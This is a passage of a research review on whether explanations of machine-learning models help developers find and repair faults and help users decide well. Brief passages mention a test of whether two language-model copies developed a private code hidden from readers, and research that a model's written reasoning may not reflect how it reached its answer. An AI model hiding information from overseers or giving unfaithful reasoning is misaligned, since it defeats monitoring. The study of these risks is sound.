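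Participants were more likely to be right when a program had chosen the group than when they saw random errors. Seeing random errors represents the ordinary method of going through a model's mistakes, so this study has a comparison that the studies of Kaur and Balayn lack. But it doesn't compare the programs with saliency maps or any other explanation, so it can't show which would help a developer more.

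Participants also made mistakes with the programs' groups. Different people often described the same group differently, and descriptions that fitted more of a group's images were no more likely to be correct. Plumb and colleagues explain how a description can fit a group and still be wrong. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of pictures of zebras with people. A program that searches for errors might collect the other 10%, and a developer who sees that group could conclude that the model always fails on such pictures. Johnson and colleagues therefore recommend testing a suspicion on new images before acting on it, since a company could otherwise waste money collecting snowy photographs it doesn't need.

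The main limitation of these programs is that they can't find a fault that causes no errors in the available data. For example, a model might rely on a hospital tag that appears on every image of a diseased lung in the test set and on no image of a healthy one. Even a few exceptions, such as diseased patients without tags, could produce a cluster of errors that reveals the fault. The practitioners in Balayn's study rarely looked for faults that cause no errors, so developers may need a routine that makes them inspect the model's right answers as well as its wrong ones.

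The two approaches could also work together. The planted-tag experiment suggests that saliency maps are most useful when the developer chooses images that contain the spurious signal. A cluster of errors may contain such images, because a shortcut often causes errors when the signal appears with the wrong class, such as snow behind a husky. The developer could examine the maps for that cluster, then edit the images to check whether the signal changes the output.

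All of these studies, published between 2019 and 2023, involved image classifiers or models of tabular data. Their results may not carry over to developers of language models, who often have no single correct answer to count errors against and may leave much of the search for faults to AI agents. In Google DeepMind's work on harmful requests, a sparse autoencoder revealed a flaw in the training data that the team had not set out to find. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple methods can uncover such flaws about as well.

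## Whether knowing the cause of a fault helps to repair it

A developer who discovers that a model relies on a hospital tag still has to repair the model. The pneumonia team of the 1990s could correct its logistic regression by changing one weight, but a neural network has no single weight for the tag. The developer has to retrain or alter the network, then test whether it does better on images where the tag doesn't help predict the answer. On the usual test images, where the tag does help, a repaired model may score slightly worse than the faulty one.

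### Penalising a model for using the wrong inputs

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, made the explanation part of the training. Someone first marks the inputs that the model should ignore in each training example, which produces a mask with a 1 for every forbidden input and a 0 for every other. Training then minimises this quantity:

loss = prediction error + λ₁ × Σ(mask × gradient)² + λ₂ × Σ(parameter)²

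The first and last terms are standard. The first is large when the model gives the correct label a low probability, and the last discourages large parameters. The new middle term penalizes gradients on forbidden pixels. A gradient measures how much the model's output (here the sum of the logarithms of its class probabilities) would change if one input changed slightly. With λ₁ at 1,000, the value in most of the experiments, a gradient of 0.03 on one forbidden pixel adds 1,000 × 0.03² = 0.9 to the loss. The same gradient on a permitted pixel adds nothing, so the model has a lower loss if it reaches the right answer using permitted pixels.

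To test this, the researchers put a small grey square in a corner of each image in a standard collection of handwritten digits. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. A network that got 96% of the original test images right got only 55% right with the squares, although it scored 99.6% in training. Test accuracy returned to the original level when the masks covered the squares.

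The researchers had planted the squares themselves and used that knowledge to make the masks. A developer who knew as much could black out the squares instead. Ross and colleagues prefer a penalty because people mark regions imprecisely, and a penalty discourages the model from using an input without destroying it. But making the masks takes work. On a simpler set of artificial images, the researchers had to mask about 1,000 examples to change which rule the network learned, or 50 if every batch of training examples included some masked ones. It is also hard to choose the strength of the penalty, because a model that uses the shortcut scores better on validation images that contain it.

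A variant of the method uses the explanations to choose which inputs to forbid. The researchers train a model without masks, forbid the inputs with the largest gradients, and train another model. They repeat this until accuracy drops or the explanations stop changing, and an expert chooses among the resulting models. On the digits, the second model already recovered the original accuracy, although nobody had marked the squares as inputs to ignore. Later models sometimes used the squares again, so the expert's choice matters.

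### Adding and removing objects

A model trained on COCO, a large collection of everyday photographs, detected 86.6% of tennis rackets in pictures with a person but only 41.2% in pictures without one. In *Finding and Fixing Spurious Patterns with Explanations* (2021), Plumb, Ribeiro and Talwalkar hid the people in pictures that showed both a person and a racket, and the model changed its answer 63% of the time. This test is a counterfactual explanation, repeated over many images to give one number. A saliency map of one such picture misleadingly suggested that the model was not relying on the person. The model missed the racket when the researchers removed the person, and still reported a racket when they removed the racket.

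The researchers ran the same test on about 2,700 pairs of objects. For 29 pairs, hiding one object changed the model's answer about the other at least 40% of the time. A user can then decide which of these patterns are spurious.

Plumb and colleagues repair the model by editing copies of the training images until the second object no longer predicts the first. Suppose 200 images fall into four groups: 90 with a racket and a person, 10 with only a racket, 10 with only a person, and 90 with neither. They remove the racket or the person from copies of the first group, and add one of the two to copies of the last. This produces 80 new images with only a racket and 80 with only a person, so every group now has 90. Half the edited images contain a racket, so traces of the editing don't become a new shortcut.

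The repair raised average precision across the 29 patterns from 46.2 to 47.3 on unedited photographs, weighted so that the spurious object gave no advantage. The score on ordinary COCO photographs fell from 64.1 to 63.7. The repaired model, without further training, also scored higher on a separate collection of objects in unusual settings, at 41.3 compared with 38.9 before the repair.

The gain was far larger for a model that relied heavily on aeroplanes to tell runways from streets. Its balanced score rose from 48.9 to 83.2, while its score on the original distribution fell by about two points. A repair can only recover the performance lost to the shortcut, which may be very little when a model also uses good evidence.

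### What the explanation adds once the fault has a name

A developer who knows that people in the images cause the fault can rebalance the data without any further explanation. In the example of 200 images, counting each of the 20 exceptions nine times would give all four groups equal weight. The developer only needs to know which images contain a person. Plumb and colleagues cite earlier comparisons in which reweighting and similar methods performed worse than edited images or penalties, but they didn't run that comparison themselves. Rebalancing also requires exceptions, and the digit experiment had none because the shade matched the digit in every training image.

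Another repair that takes little computation is to retrain only the last layer, which combines the features from earlier layers into an answer. Plumb and colleagues found that their method worked better this way than when they retrained the whole network. They still needed suitable training examples, so retraining the last layer complemented the edited images. For the tennis rackets, they also tried editing the network's internal representation of each image, which requires only a label for whether a person is present. This raised the balanced score from 79.9 to 81.0, compared with 80.5 for edited pixels, but the difference between the two methods is well within the variation between runs.

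So the explanation helped mainly by finding the fault. Counting would have been enough to find it for tennis rackets, since people appear in 54% of all the photographs and 99% of those with a racket. But the model also relied on people to detect toothbrushes, and counting would have missed this because people are no more common in photographs with toothbrushes than in the rest of the collection.

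Counting how often objects appear together can also raise false alarms. The researchers picked 13 pairs of objects and chose training images in which both objects nearly always appeared together. For five of the pairs, the models lost little or no accuracy on balanced images, so a developer who relied on the counts would have tried to repair a fault that barely existed. The test on the model itself avoids both mistakes, but it requires someone to outline every object in the images or find a substitute.

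A poor repair can make a model worse even when the diagnosis is correct. When Plumb and colleagues tried an older method, feature splitting, on the full COCO collection, the balanced score for the 29 patterns fell from 46.2 to 44.7, though results varied widely between runs.

### Putting activations into words

With a language model, there may be no object to remove. A developer may know only that the model sometimes does something strange. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe how Anthropic uses the natural language autoencoder to look for a cause. The tool's two language models both start as copies of the model under study, and it works in four steps:

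1. The researchers run the original model on some text and record its activation at one token (a word or part of a word), usually in a layer past the middle.
2. The first copy, the verbaliser, receives this activation in place of a word in a fixed prompt and writes a description of it in a few short paragraphs.
3. The second copy, the reconstructor, reads only the description and produces an activation from it.
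4. Training reduces the reconstruction loss, which is the average squared distance between the original activation and the reconstructed one.

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors. The verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward the closer the reconstruction comes to the original. The researchers report success as the fraction of variance explained:

fraction of variance explained = 1 − loss ÷ loss from always guessing the average activation

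If always guessing the average gave a loss of 0.5 and the autoencoder's loss was 0.15, the fraction would be 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5 = 0.7. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

The reconstruction loss does not reward a description for being true, or even readable. In early experiments, some verbalisers began to write garbled text while the reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on text summaries from another Claude model, which brought the fraction to about 0.3 or 0.4, and then discouraged the verbaliser from drifting too far from ordinary language. To check whether the two copies were using a private code, they shuffled the points in the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the text.

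The researchers also tested whether the descriptions were related to the model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a couplet, the description suggested that it planned to end on "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation. When the addition was strong enough, "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings, but the method worked only about half the time and some of the lines were odd.

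### The model that answered in Russian

Early training versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Spanish, Arabic or another language. In one conversation, the model replied in Russian to a user who had mentioned vodka. The word does not seem to have caused the switch, because the autoencoder's descriptions referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed the word to "champagne".

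The descriptions suggested that the model had assumed the user's first language was Russian rather than English. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then examined five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the new language well before the model began to use it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

The researchers suspected faulty fine-tuning data, in which someone had translated a foreign-language prompt into English but left the response in the original language. A model trained on such examples would learn to guess the user's "real" language from faint clues. They later found such examples in the training data.

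This is a strong example of an explanation suggesting a cause that people could then confirm without it. A script comparing the language of each prompt and response could have found the same examples, but someone would first have had to think of running it. The published account gives no figure for how much the switching fell after a repair, so it is better evidence that explanations help diagnose faults than that they lead to a better model.

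In another case, Opus 4.6 repeatedly wrote 48 as the answer to a problem although its own working gave 24. The researchers already suspected that it had memorised mathematics problems with wrong answers. They report that the autoencoder helped them trace the behaviour back to the training data, which supported their suspicion.

### False statements in the descriptions

The descriptions often contain false statements. The one for the couplet quoted an introductory line that was not in the prompt. Another, for a passage about Korean historical records, named a source that the passage did not mention. These false statements were usually related to the subject, which may make them easier to believe. Their rate stayed roughly the same throughout training, so longer training does not seem to solve the problem.

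Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading the descriptions for general themes, because claims about a text's subject were more often true than claims about names or quotations. They also give more weight to claims that recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens. Claims about the text itself can be checked against it. The references to Russian did recur across neighbouring tokens, and the vodka test and the training data provided evidence from outside the autoencoder.

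The reconstructor can also help check the claims in a description. On average, deleting a true claim worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to determine whether any single claim was true.

All of these error measurements concern statements about the text. Statements about what the model believes are harder to check, and the descriptions could present the verbaliser's own inferences from an activation as the model's. The researchers therefore treat the descriptions as a source of hypotheses and test important ones by other means, such as changing the prompt. Describing each activation also takes about 500 tokens, so applying the method to every token of a long conversation is impractical.

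### Internal features as a training signal

Deng, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *SASFT*, measured the effect of repairs on a similar language fault, in which models slip into Chinese, Russian or Korean in the middle of an answer. They used sparse autoencoders to find features that are strongly active in one language and much less active in others. The value of the Chinese feature rose in the tokens just before a model slipped into Chinese. Subtracting that feature made the slips rarer, whereas subtracting the English feature had little effect.

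The researchers then added a penalty to ordinary fine-tuning. For each language, they calculated the usual value of the Chinese feature and penalised only the amount above it. If the usual value on English text is 1, a value of 4 adds 3 to the penalty and a value of 0.5 adds nothing. They applied the penalty in several layers and used a multiplier to set its weight relative to the normal training loss.

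They compared this with two repairs that don't require looking inside the model. One used reinforcement learning to reward answers in the right language. The other lowered the probability of words from the unwanted language. The table shows the percentage of responses with unwanted Chinese after training on the larger of two datasets.

| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reward for the right language | Penalty on Chinese words | Penalty on Chinese features |
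|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.96 | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.16 | 0.52 | 0.42 | 0.28 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.81 | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.22 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.96 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

Across five models, three languages and two datasets, the feature penalty more than halved the slips in 23 of 30 cases. It reduced them more than the penalty on words did in all 30 cases, though sometimes only narrowly, and less than the reward did in two. Scores on general benchmarks rose in some cases and fell in others, mostly by less than three points.

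This is the clearest evidence here that internal features can improve a repair as well as a diagnosis, because the word penalty had the same target and did less well. The fault was already rare, so for Chinese the improvement affects fewer than one response in a hundred. The method also doesn't show why the feature rises. If mismatched training examples were the cause, as they seem to have been at Anthropic, removing them might be simpler.

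The gains are less consistent in medicine. In *Making Clinical Language Models Auditable*, Mu and Chen (2026) trained models to predict from hospital discharge notes which intensive-care patients would die within 30 days. They wanted to stop the models from relying on templates, separators and other formatting. Another language model labelled each internal feature three times, and the researchers suppressed only the features it classed all three times as formatting or anonymisation marks unrelated to death.

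Suppressing the features raised ClinicalBERT's ranking score, the same measure as for the pneumonia models, from 0.832 to 0.858. Deleting the formatting from the notes before training gave 0.855. Suppression had a clearer advantage over deletion when the researchers applied it to an earlier layer. With a model that reads longer notes, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.867, and suppression scored 0.874 or 0.864 depending on the type of sparse autoencoder. The main reason for removing the formatting was to help the models perform better on notes that use another hospital's templates, but the researchers could not test this because all the notes came from one institution.

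Developers can also use features to find out which training examples are missing. Deng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Scope*, looked for safety-related features that the existing safety examples did not activate. They had a language model write new examples for those features and kept only the examples that activated them. Qwen3-8B, trained on 4,000 real examples and 4,000 of these artificial ones, scored 77.75% on a safety test, compared with 72.00% when the artificial examples were chosen without regard to features. A model trained on 120,000 real examples scored 78.75%.

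The safety score averages how often the model resists harmful requests and how often it answers harmless ones. The score rose only because the model refused fewer harmless requests, down from 36% to 20.5%. The share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 20% to 24%, so a developer who cared mainly about blocking them might prefer the model with the lower overall score.

### Diagnoses that did not lead to a simple repair

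The Qwen team also studied models that get stuck repeating the same text. It found features that rose sharply when this happened, and confirmed that raising them caused repetition and lowering them reduced it. But the same features were active when a model repeated something for a good reason, such as copying out the choices in a multiple-choice question. The team decided that repairing the fault by penalising these features in training, as with the language slips, might damage this ability.

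*Qwen-Scope* used the features to produce bad examples for reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and learns from their scores. The team forced one answer in each group towards repetition so that the model would learn to avoid it. In all three models tested, repetition fell much faster and further than with ordinary reinforcement learning, though the effects on general benchmarks were mixed. However, the team compared this method only with training that lacked the extra bad examples. Repetitive text is easy to make by copying a sentence many times, and the experiment can't show whether that would have worked as well.

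The team had earlier tried the reverse, using features to generate better answers for the model to imitate. This failed because strengthening a feature was not enough to get several steps of reasoning right, and it could make the writing less fluent.

Information inside a model can be hard to turn into correct answers. *Interpretability without actionability* (2026) reports that, on a hazard-recognition task, a linear probe on the model's activations separated hazardous from harmless cases with a score of 0.982, yet the model's own answers caught only 65 of 144 hazards. The researchers found 3,695 sparse autoencoder features associated with hazards, but changing those features while the model ran corrected none of its errors. The best result quoted came from another way of altering activations, which corrected 19 of the 79 missed hazards but made the model miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.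 That would bring the total caught to 80.

These methods changed the model's activations as it ran, without retraining it. Deng and colleagues had found such changes unsatisfactory for language slips too, because a change in one layer had to be large to have much effect, and large changes could harm other abilities. Retraining might therefore have worked better on the hazards. A developer could also leave the model unchanged and use the probe as an alarm, but would need to test it for false alarms.

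Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, says that current methods "rarely connect understanding to action". The paper proposes a system that would let a user such as a doctor ask why a model behaved as it did, request a correction, and see the correction's predicted side effects before anyone applied it. The paper is a research agenda with planned experiments, so any gain over ordinary retraining has yet to be measured.

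## Whether explanations help non-experts understand a model and decide well

A doctor or loan officer who uses a model usually can't repair it and can only decide, case by case, whether to accept its answer. An explanation could make them feel that they understand the model, or help them pass a test of understanding, such as predicting its output on a new case. It could also raise their trust or improve their decisions. An explanation can produce one of these outcomes without the others. The fraud analysts, for example, felt better informed with explanations but made no better decisions. Yet researchers often measure one outcome and hope that the others follow.

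### What it takes to improve on the model

Suppose a model answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. Someone who accepts every answer also gets 80 right. Each time they overturn one of the model's mistakes they gain a point, and each time they overturn a correct answer they lose one:

total right = 80 + mistakes overturned − correct answers overturned

Suppose a model answers 80 of 100 questions correctly. If an explanation leads people to overturn 10 of the 20 mistakes and 5 of the 80 correct answers, they get 85 right. An explanation that only makes people accept more answers can't raise the total above 80, but it may still look like a success in an experiment. For example, if people without the explanation overturn 6 mistakes and 14 correct answers, they get 72 right. An explanation that persuades them to accept every answer then raises the total by 8, even though they no longer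 catch any mistakes.

The more accurate a model is, the harder it is for people to improve on its answers by overruling it. A model that is right 80 times in 100 gives four correct answers for every mistake, so people gain only if they are more than four times as likely to overrule a mistake as a correct answer. If the model is right 95 times in 100, they must be more than 19 times as likely.

Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, looked back at eight studies in which people had done better with a model and its explanations than on their own. In every one, the model would have done better still without them. Three of the studies measured accuracy as follows:

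| Task | People alone | Model alone | People with the model and explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake reviews | 51.1% | 87.0% | 74.6% |
| Guessing a person's income bracket | 65% | 75% | 73% |
| Judging the nutrients in food | 46% | 75% | 74% |

A hospital or court may have good reasons, such as legal responsibility, to leave a decision to a person even when a model decides better. But the people studied may simply have deferred to a better model, so the results don't show that explanations helped them catch its mistakes.

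### The average gain over predictions alone

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 27 articles in which separate groups of people did the same task with different kinds of help. The effect size is the difference between two groups' average accuracy divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individual scores vary. If the standard deviation were 10 percentage points, an effect size of 0.5 would mean 5 extra points of accuracy.

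People who had a model's predictions with explanations did considerably better than people who had no help (an effect of 0.52, based on 4,589 participants). They did only slightly better than people who had the predictions alone (an effect of 0.09, based on 7,706 participants). In the example, that would be a gain of less than one percentage point. Haag concludes that most of the benefit comes from the predictions.

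Even 0.09 may be too high, because studies with a higher risk of bias found larger effects. Haag rated this risk by checking, for instance, whether researchers had explained how they assigned people to groups and whether they had excluded participants afterwards. For the comparison with predictions alone, the effect was 0.05 in studies with a low risk of bias, 0.11 in those that raised some concerns and 0.28 in those with a high risk. The last figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only four studies, but without them the overall effect falls to 0.07, which is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. The comparison with no help at all did not show this pattern.

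Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*, combined nine articles and found that adding explanations to predictions had an average effect of 0.07, which was not significant. They estimated that the true effect in a new setting could plausibly lie anywhere from −0.59 to 0.74, so the small average may hide settings where explanations help a great deal or do real damage.

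The kind of explanation does not seem to account for these differences. In Haag's analysis, feature attributions had an effect of 0.11, similar examples 0.07 and counterfactuals −0.02, and the differences between them were not significant. Haag suspects that how well the explanation suits the task matters more.

The two analyses also classify confidence scores, such as "85% sure", differently. Schemmer and colleagues counted them as a form of explanation, while Haag allowed them as part of the prediction. Haag's test is therefore stricter in studies that showed a score, because explanations had to improve on the prediction and score together.

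Haag's analysis covers only how accurately people choose between fixed answers while the explanation is available. It leaves out experiments in which people learned from explanations and then did later cases without them, where explanations may be more useful. Müller (2024), in *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance*, reviewed 68 user studies of saliency maps. People learning to tell very similar categories apart did better on a later test when they saw the maps as feedback. Among tasks about the images themselves, this was the only kind in which the maps helped consistently.

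### Understanding the formula and missing the mistake

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people who understand a model also notice when it goes wrong. In four experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model. Within each experiment, everyone saw the same apartments and predictions, and only the presentation of the model varied. In the first experiment, the model used either two facts about each apartment (the number of bathrooms and the floor area) or eight, and only some workers saw its formula.

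People who saw the two-fact model's formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict for a new apartment, so by that test they understood it. But on ordinary apartments they followed its predictions no more closely than people who had the eight-fact model and saw no formula. Following the predictions more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than the average worker.

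The researchers also included apartments that the model priced badly. Its formula added $350,000 for each bathroom, however many bedrooms there were. One invented apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms, so the two extra bathrooms alone added $700,000. Workers who saw the formula corrected this prediction less than those who did not. On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, workers who had a model did worse than those who had none, and those who saw its formula did worst.

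A second experiment with prices closer to the US average gave much the same results. In the third, workers estimated every price themselves before they learned that there was a model. They then saw its predictions and could revise their estimates. The researchers calculated how far people moved towards the model:

weight of advice = change in the person's estimate ÷ gap between the model's prediction and the first estimate

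Someone who first estimates $800,000, sees a prediction of $1,000,000 and settles on $900,000 has a weight of advice of 0.5. Neither seeing the simple formula nor being told that the predictions came from a human expert significantly changed people's weight of advice. This time, workers who saw the formula corrected the bad predictions about as well as the others.

The researchers suspected that people who were busy with the formula had overlooked the unusual number of bathrooms, and that making their own estimate first had drawn their attention to it. In the fourth experiment, they warned some workers that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the warning, workers who saw the formula again corrected the model less, but with it there was no significant difference, which supports the idea of information overload. Workers in the first two experiments may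 also have corrected the model less because they had just worked out what it would predict and stuck close to that number. But the fourth experiment left out this step, and workers who saw the formula without the warning still corrected the model less.

The warning worked because the researchers already knew which apartments were unusual. A company would need a second system to detect such cases, as Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest. They also recommend that people make their own judgement first, and that software show the formula only when somebody asks for it. All their evidence comes from lay people and one kind of model, so results might differ for experts or other tasks.

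The readable formula did help the researchers, who could see its large weight on bathrooms and predict which apartments it would misprice. This fits Rudin's argument for readable models, at least for people who have time to study the model before anyone uses it, unlike someone who has to price a dozen apartments in a row.

Saliency maps also have mixed results in tests of how well people understand a model. Müller describes experiments in which people who saw maps learned to predict which of two similar kinds of leaf a model would choose. But the maps did not help people predict the model's answers when it often confused two similar species of fox. The maps for right and wrong answers probably looked almost the same.

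### Explanations as arguments for the model's answer

Bansal and colleagues ran experiments with 1,626 people to give explanations a better chance than they had in the eight earlier studies. They chose questions on which the model was about as accurate as the average participant, so a person would gain little by blindly following the model, and the two could correct each other's mistakes. Participants judged whether reviews of beers or books were positive, or answered logic questions from the US law school admission test. Everyone who had the model's help saw its answer, and the researchers compared explanations with a display of the model's confidence.

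People who had the model's help did better than people or the model alone, whichever display they saw. But explanations did not help significantly more than the confidence score. They often made people more accurate when the model was right and less accurate when it was wrong, and these effects nearly cancelled out.

The explanations for the reviews highlighted the words that most influenced the model's answer. A beer review may open with praise and end with a complaint. If the model calls it positive and highlights the praise, a reader may stop there and miss the complaint. The highlights may accurately reflect what influenced the model and still show only one side of the review.

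To keep people from following a model's wrong answers, Bansal and colleagues tried highlighting the words that counted against each answer as well as those in favour, in different colours. In a pilot study with 150 people, people then followed wrong answers less often, but their overall accuracy was lower than when they saw only the words in favour. In the main study, the researchers showed both sides only when the model was unsure, which did not significantly improve overall accuracy either.

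Müller found the same tendency with saliency maps. When a map highlights a sensible part of the image, people tend to infer that the model is right. In several studies, maps made people agree with the model more without making them more accurate. In one experiment, some medical experts who used maps diagnosed disease in normal images. Maps also slowed people down in some studies.

Of the 68 studies in Müller's review, 47 compared maps with no maps. Of these, 55% reported a benefit, 70% no effect and 30% harm. The figures add up to more than 100% because one study can report different results for different tasks or measures. They don't reflect how large or reliable each effect was, and only about half of the 68 studies reported a statistical analysis of how people performed.

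Splitting the results by task is more informative. Maps mostly helped people judge the model, for example for bias, in cases where the model was wrong, but when people had to classify the picture themselves, maps helped only where the model was right. That is unfortunate for a doctor, who has to judge the scan and most needs help when the model is wrong. A map that helps an engineer find a fault may therefore do nothing for the doctor who later uses the same model.

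### Explanations that make an answer easy to check

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who both worked on the experiments with Bansal, reviewed earlier studies in 2023. According to Müller's summary, they found that explanations had not improved people's performance overall, and suggested that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets people verify the model's answer.

Suppose a tenant asks a model whether a 40-page lease allows dogs. If the model says yes and points to a clause, the tenant can read the clause in a few seconds and see whether it supports the answer. If the model instead lists the words that most raised the probability of a yes, the tenant learns something about the model but still has to read the lease to check the answer. When checking an answer takes as long as working it out alone, a busy person will probably accept it without checking.

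The paper-matching experiment by Kim and colleagues fits this account. Its most successful tool let workers compare matching sentences directly, while the SHAP highlights did not show whether an article was the right one.

*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) cites an experiment in which saliency maps helped factory inspectors find defective products. An inspector who sees a bright spot on the map of a circuit board can check that part. In Müller's review, one type of map helped experienced chess players choose moves, but two other types made their choices worse. Müller suggests that maps can help when the main question is where to look.

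Maps did not help people estimate the age of a face. Most people already know where to look for wrinkles but find it hard to judge an age from them. Maps also did not help lay people identify unfamiliar birds or dogs, and made them less accurate on especially difficult pictures, which researchers had altered to cause the model to make mistakes. Someone who doesn't know what a species looks like can't tell whether the highlighted feathers belong to it, and may take the map as evidence that the model is right.

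So whether an explanation makes an answer easy to check depends on the user as well as the method. A radiologist may be able to check a highlighted shadow on a scan, but a patient would not know what it meant. These experiments fit Fok and Weld's account, but they also differed in many ways besides how much work it took to check an answer. A direct test would vary only that and keep the model and the task the same.

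Some answers are hard to check even with an explanation. If the answer is that the lease contains no rule about dogs, the explanation has no clause to cite. A prediction that a borrower will default is about the future, so the loan officer can check the facts behind it but not the prediction itself. This may help explain why SHAP and LIME helped the fraud analysts so little. An analyst can see that a purchase was unusually large, but that doesn't establish fraud, because many honest customers make large purchases.

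### More trust is not always an improvement

Explainability is only weakly correlated with users' trust in a model, although people often expect explanations to create trust. In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. This means that only about 4% of the variation in trust (0.19 squared) goes with variation in explainability. Atf and Lewis call the correlation moderate in their abstract but weak in their results section, and weak is correct by the scale they use.

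A correlation also does not show that explanations caused the trust, since people may trust a model for reasons unrelated to how it works. Atf and Lewis describe a project in Vienna in which residents helped design a carbon footprint calculator. The residents appreciated the detailed account of the calculations, but they trusted the tool mainly because researchers had made it rather than a company.

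A higher correlation would not necessarily be better. In the wolf and husky experiment, the explanations were useful because they lowered trust in a bad model. An explanation that raised trust equally in good and bad models would increase the correlation while making people easier to mislead. Researchers can detect this only if they vary the model's quality and record whether people's trust changes with it. Two thirds of the 90 studies measured trust by questionnaire, and people's answers may differ from their behavior. In the first apartment experiment, workers who saw the simple formula reported more confidence in the model's predictions than those who had the complex model and no formula, but they followed the predictions no more closely.

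### Explanations written by language models

Language models can now put technical explanations into everyday words. Truss and colleagues tested whether this helps with the charts that explanation methods produce, which are often hard to read. A common SHAP chart, for example, has a row of dots for each feature. Each dot's position shows how far that feature moved one prediction, and its colour shows whether the feature's value was high or low.

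The researchers showed 128 people seven explanations, including this kind of SHAP chart, a LIME chart and a saliency map of a circuit board. Each person saw all seven both with and without a text by GPT-5.6 Sol, a language model given the image and background information about the task. After each one, they rated two statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). One was "I understand how the model works" and the other was about whether they trusted its prediction.

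With the text, the average rating for understanding rose from 3.61 to 3.96, and for trust from 3.76 to 4.01. Understanding rose for all seven explanations, and the gains were larger among people who had rarely used explanation tools. Results were very similar for the 75 of 128 participants who passed all the attention and honesty checks. An earlier study with 63 people and an older model, GPT-4o, also found gains.

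Both ratings record what people felt. Participants did not have to predict an output, find a mistake or make a decision. Truss and colleagues calculate that nearly all of the gain in trust went along with the gain in felt understanding. They say the texts may have helped people understand the charts, or may have sounded logical enough to give them an illusion of understanding.

The text about the circuit board could have improved readers' understanding of the map or increased their trust in the system. It correctly stated that the map shows where the model found something unusual, not why it did so or what kind of defect it is. A reader who remembered this would understand the map better. But the researchers had also instructed the language model to describe how the explanation helps users and to mention any gains in accuracy, so the text ended by reporting that such maps had raised factory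 inspectors' accuracy from 88.6% to 96.3%. That gain is a reason to trust the system, but it doesn't show whether the prediction for this circuit board is right.

The experiment compared the texts only with no text, not with a placebo, so almost any fluent paragraph might have raised the ratings.

A language model's text can also be wrong, either because the chart misrepresents the model being explained or because the text misreads the chart. A reader who needs the text to understand the chart would find it hard to notice either mistake. Language models can also explain their own answers step by step, but Atf and Lewis cite research showing that this written reasoning may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

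Some studies have measured people's performance as well as their feelings. Truss and colleagues mention a system that let people ask questions about a model in conversation and improved their performance on objective tasks. They also cite a radiology study in which step-by-step explanations from a language model improved diagnoses. They describe the comparison inconsistently, once as having no language model and once as having the model's standard output. The difference matters because, as Haag found, most of the benefit may come from the predictions rather than the explanations.

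For high-stakes uses, Truss and colleagues recommend testing comprehension, the ability to detect errors, and whether people rely on the model when they should. Their own materials would suit such tests. One of the charts came from a model that predicts demand for rental bikes, so researchers could ask participants which of two days the model predicts will be busier. They could also give some participants a text that describes the chart incorrectly and count how many notice. If those participants felt as well informed as the others, ratings of how informed people felt would be weak evidence that anyone had understood the model.

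## Whether explanations help people affected by a decision to challenge it

A loan officer who doubts a model's answer can overrule it, but the applicant can only accept the decision or challenge it. A refused applicant may want to know whether to contest the refusal, what to change before applying again, and whether the lender treated them unfairly. Each question requires different information. An applicant who learns what income would have secured the loan can plan another application, but still doesn't know whether other people had to earn as much.

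### Choosing which counterfactual to give

Wachter and colleagues wanted organisations to give counterfactual explanations, such as the income that would have secured a loan, for all automated decisions, including favourable ones and those in which a person also played a part. To find a counterfactual, a program keeps the model fixed and searches for the inputs that give the lowest value of:

λ × (model's output − desired output)² + distance from the applicant's real inputs

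The program raises λ until the output is close enough to the desired one. To measure distance, Wachter and colleagues divide the change in each input by how much that input typically varies between people (its median distance from the median) and add up the results. This measure tends to produce counterfactuals that change only a few inputs and so are easier to put in a letter.

The applicant with the points score needed either 5,000 more in income or one fewer missed payment. Suppose income typically varies by 10,000 and missed payments by one. The distances are then 0.5 and 1, so the program picks the higher income. If income typically varies by only 4,000, the higher income is 1.25 away and the program picks the missed payment. The applicant and the lender's formula are the same in both cases, but in the second the applicant is given a reason they can't act on, because they can't undo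 a missed payment.

Wachter and colleagues suggest giving people several counterfactuals, each describing a change that would have led to a different decision. This can help people contest a decision. Suppose a lender rejects an applicant who would have been approved with either a higher income or no missed payment on record, but the missed payment was really another customer's, recorded under the wrong name. A letter that mentioned only income would be true, but it would give the applicant no reason to check the payment record. They might spend a year looking for a better-paid job when they could have had the error corrected in a week.

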